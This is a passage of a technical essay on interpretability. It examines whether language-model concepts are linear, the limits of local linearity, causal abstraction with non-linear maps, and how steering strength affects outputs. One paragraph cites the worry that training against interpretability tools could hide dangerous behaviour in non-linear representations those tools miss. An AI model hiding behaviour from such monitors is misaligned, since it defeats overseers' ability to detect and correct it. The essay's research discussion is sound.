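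On the weekday circle, for example, rotating Monday's activation towards the Wednesday vector passes through the same directions as adding multiples of that vector. So with this rotation, as with addition, how far to go depends on the starting day, and "one day later" has no fixed target.

Rotation in a fixed plane could in principle handle this case. *Angular Steering* gives a second formula, which rotates the part of h in the plane by a fixed angle instead of to a fixed angle. In the plane of the idealized weekday circle, with the circle's centre as the origin, a rotation of 51.4 degrees would move every day forward by one. But the paper's method for choosing a plane would not give this one, because it starts with a difference of means, which is zero for "one day later", and takes its second axis from the differences between layers, not from the other values of the concept.

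## Whether local linearity makes the linear representation hypothesis trivially true

Someone who accepts that concepts follow curves can still keep part of the linear representation hypothesis by claiming only that concepts are locally linear. The trouble is that nearly everything is. Let c(h) be any smooth function of the activation, with gradient g at h. Taylor's theorem gives

c(h + δ) = c(h) + g·δ + an error of at most L‖δ‖²/2,

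where L is an upper limit on the second derivatives of c in any direction. The error shrinks faster than the predicted change, so from close enough c looks as straight as we like. The only requirement is that c is smooth. It could be the probability that the next word is joyful, or the probability that it has an odd number of letters, and the network could have random weights and never have seen any text. If "concepts are locally linear" means no more than this, no experiment on a smooth network could contradict it.

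The global form of the hypothesis has also been vague. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* (2023), Veitch recalled setting out to learn whether the hypothesis was true, but quickly turning to what it meant. Veitch counted at least three things that people call a linear representation.

### Linear with respect to what?

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt raises a similar question about calling the residual stream linear. He agrees that a late activation is the sum of the outputs of all the layers before it, and so is linear in those outputs. But this doesn't help predict how adding a vector v at an earlier layer changes the late activation. Every layer in between then receives a different activation and produces a different output, so the change is not just v, or any simple function of v.

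For example, suppose a one-dimensional stream holds the number h and the next layer adds h². If h is 1, the result is 1 + 1 = 2. If we first add 1 to the stream, the result is 2 + 4 = 6. Adding 1 therefore changes the result by 4, even though the stream is a sum in both cases.

Hewitt also notes that a network without residual connections fits the same description, with the latest layer's output multiplied by 1 and all earlier outputs by 0. Linearity in this sense therefore gives no reason to expect steering to work. The architecture does guarantee something stronger at the last layer, where the log-odds between words are linear in the activation. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors often works in earlier layers too, perhaps because residual connections make functions that rely on addition easier to learn. But the success of adding vectors in earlier layers is an experimental finding, and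 each method that depends on it needs its own evidence.

### How far the approximation reaches

Local linearity becomes a real claim once it comes with a distance. Take a step of length s along the gradient. The predicted change in c is ‖g‖s and the error is at most Ls²/2, so the error as a fraction of the prediction is at most

Ls/(2‖g‖).

This stays under a chosen limit ε as long as

s ≤ 2ε‖g‖/L.

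The right-hand side is a guaranteed range of validity. It is long when c is steep and short when the slope changes quickly.

For example, suppose c is sin(kx) and the step starts at x = 0. The slope there is k and the second derivative never exceeds k² in magnitude, so the guaranteed range is 2ε/k. The table uses ε = 0.1, which allows a 10% error, and also gives the distance at which the error actually reaches that level.

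| k | Guaranteed range | Actual range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.079 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.0079 |

The actual range is about four times as long as the guaranteed range because the guarantee covers the worst case, while the sine's second derivative is zero at x = 0. Taylor's theorem applies equally to all four functions. If natural activations vary by about 1, the slope at zero is accurate for all of them when k = 0.1. When k = 100, the function completes about 16 cycles over that distance, so the slope is useless for almost all of them.

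The range over which a linear approximation is accurate means little unless we compare it with the natural variation in the activations. If we multiplied all activations by ten and adjusted the later layers to match, the range would be ten times as long, but its ratio to the natural variation would stay the same. On the weekday circle, for instance, the tangent at Monday is accurate for only about a third of the way to Tuesday.

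The guaranteed range also depends on the direction of the step. At an angle φ to the gradient, the predicted change is multiplied by cos φ but the error bound is the same, so the range is also multiplied by cos φ. A steering vector with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the gradient has a fifth of the range. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 1/64, which reduces a range of 0.2 along the gradient to 0.003.

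### Other requirements

A useful direction should also work for more than one activation. If the second derivatives are at most L, the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Within the range that guarantees an error below 10%, the gradient can change by at most 20% of its length, which turns it by at most 11.5 degrees. So if that range is long enough to include other activations, roughly the same direction works for them too.

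A concept's gradient can point in the same direction everywhere without the concept being linear. If c(h) = σ(w·h), the gradient always points along w, but its length varies. The slope at w·h = 0 overestimates the change in c by about 10% once w·h reaches 1.2, and by much more at larger values. Ranking activations by w·h therefore gives the right order for how strongly they express the concept, but a steering coefficient chosen from that slope will not have the expected effect.

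When the gradient changes direction from place to place, we can measure how many dimensions the gradients span. Listing separate gradients for 1,000 contexts in a 4,096-dimensional space takes about 4.1 million numbers. If the gradients are all combinations of the same six directions, listing those directions and the coefficients for every context takes about 31,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. If the gradients span hundreds of dimensions, calling the concept locally linear adds little to the list of measured gradients.

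Finally, people who steer towards several concepts at once need the effects to add up. For two changes δ₁ and δ₂, this means that

c(h + δ₁ + δ₂) − c(h) ≈ [c(h + δ₁) − c(h)] + [c(h + δ₂) − c(h)].

For tiny changes, additivity is again automatic, since the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by at most L‖δ₁‖‖δ₂‖. For larger changes, it can fail even if c is linear in each concept alone. For example, let c = xy, starting from x = y = 1. Raising either x or y to 2 increases c by 1, but raising both increases c by 3 rather than 2.

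Earlier results meet these requirements to very different degrees. Golden's matrix changes with every input, so it offers no shared direction, no saving in dimensions and no prediction of how effects combine. The Jacobian lens's vectors also worked in new contexts, which is evidence of a shared direction, but the experiments did not test whether the size of each effect matched a linear prediction or whether several effects add up. Hernandez and colleagues' averaged Jacobians also worked for new subjects but underestimated the size of the change, so the direction stayed accurate over a longer distance than the slope did.

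Even a function that meets every requirement may have nothing to do with a concept. If w is a random vector, the function w·h is exactly linear at any distance, has the same gradient everywhere, needs only one dimension and is perfectly additive. The tests are informative only if c measures something researchers chose beforehand, such as the probability of an honest answer.

### Bending the coordinates until any algorithm fits

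By Taylor's theorem, any smooth function looks linear in a small enough region, so researchers can find linearity just by shrinking the region. Those who look for curved representations risk the opposite mistake of curving the coordinates until they find whatever they were looking for.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study this risk in causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In one of their tasks, the network receives four inputs, a, b, c and d, and must decide whether "a equals b" has the same truth value as "c equals d". A natural algorithm computes the two equalities, then compares them. To test whether a network does this, researchers use a reversible map φ to convert its activations into new coordinates, and assign some of these to each equality. They run the network on two inputs, copy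 the coordinates for one equality from the second run into the first, convert back with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish its computation. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should match the one the algorithm gives after the same replacement. The score is the percentage of replacements for which the two answers match.

Most such studies require φ to be linear, usually a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction a perfect φ exists for any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

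- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with all finite texts.
- Different inputs always have different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order of layers, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on there being far more real numbers than inputs. Sutter and colleagues choose φ so that each coordinate by itself identifies the activation, and therefore the input, from which one can work out any variable in the algorithm. The coordinate assigned to "a equals b" thus determines whether a equals b, but only by identifying the input, as a passport number determines someone's height only by identifying the person.

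Swapping a coordinate then produces a mixture of serial numbers that no input has. The inverse map φ⁻¹ must send this mixture to some activation, but the definition doesn't restrict which one. Sutter and colleagues compute the algorithm's output after the swap, then choose an unused activation from which the network produces the same output. An unused activation is always available, because each output has uncountably many candidates and there are only countably many mixtures. The map contains the algorithm's calculation, so we can learn nothing from a perfect score about how the network computes its outputs.

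### Random networks with perfect scores

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues tested those experimentally, using reversible neural networks as non-linear maps. In a small network trained on the equality task, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in the first two, which would normally suggest that the two equalities are no longer easy to separate there. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. Even when the network had random weights, the most complex map scored over 80%.

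The language experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Non-linear maps scored 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

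The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, and the linear map's score rose along with the model's accuracy. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start, so its score could not show when the model began to learn the task.

The appendix to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes an experiment on networks trained to use a known solution. The task has two equivalent solutions, just as "(A and B) or (B and C)" is equivalent to "B and (A or C)". Sutter and colleagues trained a network to hold the intermediate results of the first solution in its second layer. With linear maps, the first solution then scored about 100% from that layer on, and the second scored about 75%. When they trained a network on the second solution instead, the second scored about 100% and the first about 65%. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect scores to both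 solutions in both networks, so those scores could not be used to tell which solution a network had learned.

These results call for caution about the curved view but do not refute it. A spline through seven weekday centroids is far less flexible than a reversible network with eight layers, and researchers can fit a curve to some values and check it on others. The danger grows with each adjustment researchers make after seeing the data, such as replacing years with their logarithms or choosing how many principal components to keep.

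### Prediction as the test

Even if a perfect map exists, it may be hard to learn. Sutter and colleagues tried to match the equality network to an algorithm that merely copies the first input and computes the answer from it in one step. The non-linear map scored no more than 55% on its own training examples when there were 1.28 million of them, but over 99% when there were only 1,000. Guessing would give about 50%. The map seems to have had enough capacity to memorize a small table of swaps but not a large one.

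Testing on new inputs exposes this kind of memorization. In the main language experiments, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences, and the test could not distinguish the trained model from a randomly initialized one when the maps were non-linear. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for testing, even complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one still did fairly well.

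Geiger, Harding and Icard build their reply on this point in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose definition of computation almost any physical system carries out almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to keep a loose definition. A map like the one in the proof lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms, at least in principle. But it lacks explanatory value, which they think comes mostly from predicting what a system will do in new situations.

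In their example, a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike in the same way (both pairs match, or neither does). If the child really uses the algorithm with two equalities, this ability should carry over to pairs of arrows pointing up or down. A map that works only for the shapes and faces used to build it gives no reason to expect that it will carry over. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who used variables found with linear maps to help predict how language models handle altered versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

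This reply also applies to local linearity. A gradient measured at one activation explains something to the extent that it predicts the effects of larger steps, or of the same step in other contexts. These predictions can fail even though the gradient is guaranteed to exist.

But the reply does not single out straight lines. Geiger, Harding and Icard think linear maps may often suit the way networks process information, but they expect researchers will also need curved shapes like those for months and weekdays. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because the linear map's score followed the model's progress, but say they cannot justify this formally. Even linear maps may learn part of the task themselves, since they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. For now, Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether linearity is a reasonable assumption.

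### Versions that can fail

The versions of the hypothesis differ a great deal in how much evidence could count against them.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Every concept has a gradient at every activation | Nothing, if the network is smooth |
| The residual stream is a sum of layer outputs | Nothing |
| Some features have directions | A long search that finds none |
| Nearly all features have directions | Many features that the network uses but that have no direction |
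| Features lie in separate subspaces of at most k dimensions | Features that need more than k |
| A named concept has one direction at a given layer | Directions that differ between contexts |
| A named concept is linear to within 10% over a stated distance | Larger errors within that distance |

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features have directions, from a strong form, that nearly all do. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, since finding many features with directions is not strong evidence that nearly all features have them. The weak form is of limited use for monitoring a model for dishonesty, because it can be true even if dishonesty has no direction.

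*DL models are secretly linear* (2023), an essay that mostly favours linearity, raises the possibility that researchers notice only the linear features and miss everything else. It adds that training a model against interpretability tools could push dangerous behaviour into non-linear representations that those tools would not detect. One of the essay's possible explanations for linearity also involves a Taylor expansion, but in the weights. Large networks move only a short way from their initial weights during training, so their outputs may be nearly linear in the weights. This would not make them linear in the activations. For instance, a·sin(100x) is exactly linear in the weight a, but it is close to linear in x only over a short range.

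If every feature must have a single direction, the weekday circle is a counterexample to the strong form. Olah's definition avoids this problem by allowing features with several dimensions. That change is reasonable, but if the permitted number of dimensions rises with every new counterexample, no experiment could refute the strong form, just as none could refute Taylor's theorem. Its defenders would have to fix the number in advance for the strong form to be testable.

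Dmitry Vaintrob proposes a more flexible version in *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*. Vaintrob wants to explain why linear regression, a far simpler method, reproduces so much of how a neural network's errors change with its size and training data. Vaintrob suggests that a network's computation splits, at least locally, into many features, each in its own low-dimensional subspace. The network then processes these features separately or in small groups, usually non-linearly. Within each subspace, the data lie on a fairly smooth surface, and the quantity the network is learning is roughly linear over short distances. If each weight update also affects mainly a small cluster of similar examples, learning from that cluster amounts to linear regression.

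Vaintrob stresses that "local" is meaningful here only in low dimensions, because points in a high-dimensional space are nearly all far apart. If N points are spread evenly over k dimensions, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is very roughly N^(−1/k) times the width of the spread. For 100 million activations, that fraction is 0.0001 for k = 2, 0.1 for k = 8 and 0.42 for k = 21, which is about the dimension that Shafran and colleagues' errors imply for the activation surface in an early layer of Gemma. With 21 dimensions, a linear approximation that holds over a tenth of the spread's width would usually cover only one of the 100 million activations, so no other natural activation would be close enough to test it.

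The approximation may still be testable if the concept depends on only two or three of the 21 dimensions, because many activations will then be close together in the dimensions that matter. This is why Vaintrob's subspaces have to be small, and it makes the claim falsifiable. Vaintrob tentatively offers a less demanding prediction, that a network should resemble a collection of linear regressions at different scales, with some mixture of linear and non-linear learning at every scale. Almost any result would fit this prediction unless it also specified the mixture.

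The version that Park and colleagues tested is much easier to refute, because it makes an exact prediction about held-out word pairs, and that prediction failed for one of their concepts. A local claim could be just as exact. For example, it might state that moving activations along one vector at layer 20 changes the log-odds of an honest answer by an amount within 10% of the prediction. The claim would cover steps up to the distance between the average honest and dishonest activations, on prompts not used to fit the vector.

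## What happens as the steering coefficient grows

Researchers can test how far a linear prediction holds by raising the steering coefficient α until the prediction fails. In most experiments, a small α shifts the odds of a behaviour, a moderate α brings the behaviour out clearly, and a large α ruins the text. A simple model with no curvature reproduces much of this pattern, so the breakdown alone is not clear evidence of curvature, even though a long step along a tangent does leave a curved surface.

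### A steady shift in log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make certain statements. The answer that fits a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the rest. They steered with a difference-of-means vector, with α between −10 and 10, and put up to 128 example answers from the persona in the prompt. Over the middle of this range, a short formula predicted the log-odds of the persona's answer:

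log-odds = aα + b + γN^κ.

Here N is the number of examples, b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, and a, γ and κ are constants chosen to fit the data. The exponent κ is below 1 because later examples add less than earlier ones. The term aα is the straight-line rise that the linear representation hypothesis predicts.

Suppose the log-odds start at −4 and each unit of α adds 2. The probability of the persona's answer is then 2% at α = 0, 12% at 1, 50% at 2 and 88% at 3, so a steady increase in log-odds can look like a sudden change in behaviour. If the examples in the prompt add another 2, the same change comes one unit of α earlier. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama's probabilities for values of α left out of the fit. Results for Qwen, Gemma and a 70-billion-parameter Llama were similar.

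The formula worked for α between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for two nihilistic personas. Outside these ranges, the effect of steering faded and the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples.

The fit uses averages over many prompts, so it does not determine how a single prompt responds. If each prompt switched abruptly from one answer to the other at its own value of α, and these values were suitably spread out, the average would follow the same smooth curve.

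### Plateaus and jumps

Other experiments found abrupt switches. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, rotated early activations in GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping their length fixed. They tracked the change in output with KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and they call this flat stretch a plateau. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output changed as soon as the rotation began.

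A flat start is partly due to the choice of measure, because KL divergence grows as α² near zero even if every log-odds changes linearly. The comparison with random vectors is therefore more important evidence than the flat start.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with A + t(B − A), where A and B are the activations for two prompts, and raised t from 0 to 1. With "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as its last word, the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. With prompts that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, while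 untrained models responded almost linearly, so training must produce the plateaus.

In *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the components of GPT-2 Large that cause the plateaus. Holding the outputs of the attention blocks at their average over the whole path hardly changed the curves, but doing the same to the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, removed the plateaus. A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost the same plateaus, but its developers had made it from an ordinary GPT-2, so its MLPs may have replaced functions that normalization used to perform. The plateaus were also flatter when there were more layers between the change and the measurement. The Jacobians of the MLPs were largest at the jump, just as the Jacobian on the weekday circle is largest between days.

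These findings are compatible with an even shift in log-odds. The plateau experiments change one token's activation near the start of the network, whereas people usually steer in the middle, where fewer layers remain to sharpen the response. In Qwen2-1.5B, Janiak and colleagues found smoother curves when they changed activations at layer 7 instead of layer 1. A steering vector also points towards a concept, and activations leave a plateau sooner in some directions than in others.

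Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured this last effect in six models. They rotated activations towards a concept direction, such as gender or wealth, and recorded how far they could go before the output changed by a set amount. Then they tried mixtures of two concepts. If x and y are the parts of the step along the two directions when the plateau ends, and x₁ and y₁ are the steps needed along each direction alone, the results fit

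(x/x₁)^p + (y/y₁)^p = 1.

Once each direction is given its own scale, p = 2 means that only the size of the step matters. A larger p means that a step along a mixture of concepts has to be longer than a step along a single concept. The median p in Gemma-2-9B was 2.3 for concept directions and close to 2 for random directions and for differences between unrelated texts. The effect is consistent but small, since at p = 2.3 an equal mixture needs a step only about 5% longer, compared with 41% for two fully independent thresholds. The true effect may be stronger, because the concept directions are imperfect. In a small network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

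Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as error correction. Features that share dimensions interfere, so a network needs to be insensitive to small amounts of many features at once while still responding to a substantial amount of one. They also suggest an explanation closer to the curved view, in which activations may lie on a manifold and later layers may push small deviations back onto it. Their measurements are compatible with both explanations.

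### Why most words become more likely and then less

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived the effects of α in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each context j has its own activation h_j, and a matrix W turns it into a score, or logit, for every word, with no layers in between and no normalization. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. They assume that training has made these probabilities match the data.

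The steering vector v is a difference of means between contexts that express the target concept and contexts that do not. Because W is linear, adding αv adds α times the difference between the average logits of the two groups. Each logit is the log of the word's probability plus a constant for the context, and the constants cancel in the softmax. What remains for a word z is

M(z) = mean log p(z) over the positive contexts − mean log p(z) over the negative ones.

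After steering, the probability is

p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)e^(αM(z′)).

Steering therefore multiplies each word's probability by its own exponential, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The derivative with respect to α is

p_α(z)(M(z) − the average of M under p_α).

A word gets more likely as long as its M is above the current average. But steering keeps moving probability to words with a high M, which raises the average until it is above every word's M except the highest.

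For example, suppose we steer towards joy after "She felt", and only four words can follow. The last column gives the increase in cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual next word.

| α | tired (M = −1) | fine (M = 0) | happy (M = 1) | ecstatic (M = 2) | happy or ecstatic | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 10% | 0 |
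| 1 | 26% | 36% | 29% | 9% | 38% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5% | 19% | 42% | 34% | 76% | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 5% | 29% | 65% | 95% | 3.29 |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 6% | 94% | 99.9% | 7.91 |

The probability of "fine" peaks at about α = 0.75 and that of "happy" at about 1.9, although every logit changes linearly with α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that words outside the target concept always peak before words inside it. So over some range of α, target words become more likely, other words become less likely, and no single word dominates yet.

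### Whole concepts and overall accuracy

In this model, the total probability of the target concept never falls as α grows. The slope of its log-odds is the average M of the words in the concept minus the average M of all other words, and this difference is always positive. If the difference were constant, the probability would follow an exact logistic curve. In the example, the log-odds of "happy or ecstatic" rise by 1.65 to 1.72 for each unit of α up to 3, so the slope is nearly constant, close to the straight line that Bigelow and colleagues measured.

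By contrast, an off-target concept that contains neither the word with the highest M nor the one with the lowest has a total probability that goes to zero as α grows, according to the theorem's formula. The same happens to "fine". The paper's prose says the probability returns to its unsteered value, but the proof gives zero. This limit is consistent with Park and colleagues' theorem that steering one concept doesn't change the log-odds of an independent one. For example, steering towards joy could send the probabilities of an English word and its French translation towards zero while the odds between them stay the same.

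For small α, the increase in cross-entropy is approximately

½ Var(M)α²,

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the possible next words, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of the cross-entropy, where the slope is zero. In the example the variance is 0.49, so the increase is about 0.0025 at α = 0.1 and four times that at α = 0.2. Since the shift in log-odds grows in proportion to α and the cost grows with its square, gentle steering is cheap for what it achieves. A real model is not exactly at the minimum, so a small linear term could remain.

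Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and on 12 concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. As α grew, the probabilities of most of the words they plotted rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was lowest near α = 0 and rose as α moved away from zero in either direction.

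The curves for whole concepts were mostly S-shaped, with exceptions, especially for steering in early layers. In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for evil rose, dipped and rose again as steering increased, because the language model used as a judge of whether the concept was present had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions removed most of the early rise.

### When the prompt no longer matters

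In the simplified model, cross-entropy grows without limit, roughly in proportion to α once α is large. In real transformers it levels off, and normalization explains why. If we add αv to the residual stream at some layer, the final activation is

h + αv + R(α),

where h is the unsteered activation at that layer and R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add. Each later layer normalizes its input before reading it, so its output stays below some fixed size however large α gets. The term αv has no such limit. Once it is much longer than the other two terms combined, the final activation points almost exactly along v.

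After the final normalization, written LN, only that direction is left, and the logits approach

LN(v)Wᵀ.

This expression doesn't depend on the prompt, so the steered model gives the same next-word probabilities after a recipe as after a legal contract. A negative α leads to LN(−v)Wᵀ in the same way.

The words that v makes most likely in this limit are often related to the concept. At α = 200, the ten most likely next words included "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. For lying, they included "truth", "thieves" and "spiritual".

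The limit may also explain why Bigelow and colleagues' probabilities drifted to 50%. Suppose strong steering makes the model answer "Yes" 90% of the time, whatever the question. "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so the average probability of an answer that fits the persona is (90 + 10)/2 = 50%. Any other fixed preference gives the same result. A score of 50% therefore does not mean the model has become undecided about the persona.

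A large enough disturbance to the activations can also make an image classifier's output nearly independent of its input. In *APEX* (2026), the distributions of outputs for different images became nearly identical as the random noise added to the activations grew.

### Traits peak while coherence falls

Concept probability is a poor measure of text quality. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at layer 15, with coefficients from 1 to 20. The behaviours included personality traits, deception, writing styles, and personas such as pirates and Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for trait expression, coherence and relevance to the question.

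As the steering coefficient grew, trait expression rose at first, peaked at a low to moderate coefficient and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily from the start and approached zero at the largest coefficients. Steered answers averaged 49 for coherence, against about 88 for answers from models that were only instructed to play the part. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

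Different instructions to the judges may explain why trait expression declines in Bas and Novak's results but follows an S-shaped curve in those of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, whereas Bas and Novak's followed a detailed description of each trait. A reply that repeats "ecstatic" fifty times could therefore pass the first test but fail the second. In the four-word example, "ecstatic" has 94% of the probability at α = 5, so linear logits and a softmax are enough to produce that kind of text.

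Bas and Novak's ranking of the behaviours is less certain. In the sweep over coefficients, personas such as pirates reached higher peaks than personality traits, but in the comparison with prompting, steering scored 91 for personality traits and 67 for personas. Public figures came last in both.

They also found that the distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked (correlation −0.045). More examples did help. For a vegan persona, vectors from larger datasets could be used with larger coefficients before quality collapsed. Noise in the vector could explain this. If v is the true direction plus a random error, and the error is as long as the true part with 10 examples, then it is about a third as long with 100. A step of the same size along the true direction would then bring about a third as much unwanted change. The vector would also be shorter,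 which fits their observation that the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as they added data.

### Separating the causes of breakdown

The simplified model has exactly linear logits and no surface for activations to leave. Even so, its word probabilities rise and fall as α grows, and its output collapses onto a single word. Breakdown at large α alone therefore does not show that activations lie on a curved manifold. At least four causes could contribute to the breakdown.

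| Cause | Effect as α grows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Words compete for a fixed total probability | Measure log-odds between fixed pairs of words |
| Normalization | The steering vector crowds out the rest of the activation | Compare with the curve that normalization alone predicts |
| Non-linear later layers | The response is flat, then jumps | Hold the later layers' outputs at their unsteered values |
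| Curvature | The activation leaves the surface | Compare equally large edits that end on and off the surface |

Log-odds remove the effect of the softmax. In the example, the log-odds of "happy" against "fine" rise by exactly 1 per unit of α, even where both words are becoming less likely. But a bend in the log-odds is still not evidence of curvature, because normalization can cause one. If the final activation is h_L + αv, with the two vectors perpendicular, the log-odds of two words have the form

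(A + αB)/√(‖h_L‖² + α²‖v‖²),

where A and B are constants. With every constant and length equal to 1, this rises from 1 at α = 0 to 1.41 at α = 1, then falls back towards 1. The saturation of the angle at 90 degrees thus produces an inverted U without any help from the concept's geometry.

This formula is exact if we hold everything the later layers add at its unsteered value, so that αv reaches the final normalization unchanged. Any difference between this curve and the model's real response must then come from the later layers. Shinkle and Heimersheim's experiment with the MLP blocks is a version of this comparison, and it suggests that the later layers account for the jumps in GPT-2 Large. In a related experiment, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the words that dominated at large α were generally those with extreme values of M, as the theory predicts, when they steered at the last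 layer, but generally not when they steered in the middle layers.

The effect of curvature is harder to isolate because curvature does no damage on its own. An activation off the surface causes trouble only if the later layers process it badly, which they may well do because they did not receive such activations in training. Freezing those layers is a poor test of curvature because it would remove the damage whether or not the surface is curved. A better test would compare edits of equal length that raise the concept's log-odds equally but end at different distances from the surface.

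A large steering coefficient can push an activation out of its natural range even without any curvature. If v runs from the average male activation to the average female one, adding 10v to the male average overshoots the female average by nine times the length of v, along a straight line. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that very strong steering pushes activations outside the region where the concept's probability is defined, which could happen on a flat surface or a curved one.

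Steering from several activations that express the concept to different degrees can distinguish these cases. If the surface is flat but has an edge, damage should begin at the same final position along v, so steps can be longer from activations that start further back. If the surface is curved and v is recomputed as the tangent at each starting activation, damage should begin at a similar step length for all of them.

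### Choosing a coefficient

People who steer models can choose α without knowing which cause is responsible. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the largest α at which the output still depends on the prompt and has not collapsed onto a few words. Within that limit, they suggest choosing the α that brings out the concept most while keeping the increase in cross-entropy below a set amount. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule, maximizing honesty or compassion while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its normal level.

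A value of α from one paper is of little use in another because steering vectors differ in length. Taimeskhanov and colleagues plot results up to α = 200 for their ordinary vectors and up to α = 2,000 for vectors rescaled to a standard length. Herbster and colleagues scale v so that α = 1 equals the average gap between honest and dishonest activations, which makes it easier to see when a step goes beyond the natural range.

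The best value also depends on the prompt. In the four-word example, the probability of "happy" peaks at α = 1.9, but it peaks at about 3 if "happy" and "ecstatic" start out ten times less likely. A single coefficient for all prompts will therefore be too weak for some and too strong for others.

Herbster and colleagues adjust the steering strength for each token. One of their methods uses a classifier to separate honest from dishonest activations, then moves every token on the dishonest side to a set position along v, near the honest average, and leaves the other tokens alone. In Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, this usually preserved general abilities better than adding the same αv to every token, and it caused less repetition in long conversations. With a fixed coefficient, Llama's coherence also dropped severely when they steered strongly towards compassion beyond layer 30 of 80. The advantage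 could come from not pushing honest tokens past their natural range or from changing fewer tokens, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

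## Whether following the curve steers better than a straight line

If steering fails because activations leave the surface, a path that follows the surface should do better than a straight one. On the idealized weekday circle, the midpoint of a straight path from Monday's centroid to Thursday's is only 0.22 radii from the centre, where no day lies. Straight paths between closer days stay nearer the circle.

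| Days apart | Length of chord | Length of arc | Arc divided by chord | Chord's halfway point, distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87R | 0.90R | 1.03 | 0.90R |
| 2 | 1.56R | 1.80R | 1.15 | 0.62R |
| 3 | 1.95R | 2.69R | 1.38 | 0.22R |

The curved and straight paths start and end at the same points, so they can differ only in between. Someone who just wants the model to answer "Thursday" can move the activation directly to Thursday's centroid. The curve matters to someone who wants the intermediate values or doesn't know how far to steer.

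### Splines through known answers

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two kinds of path on questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They took the last token's activation at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, kept its 64 leading principal components, and fitted a spline through the centroids for each answer.

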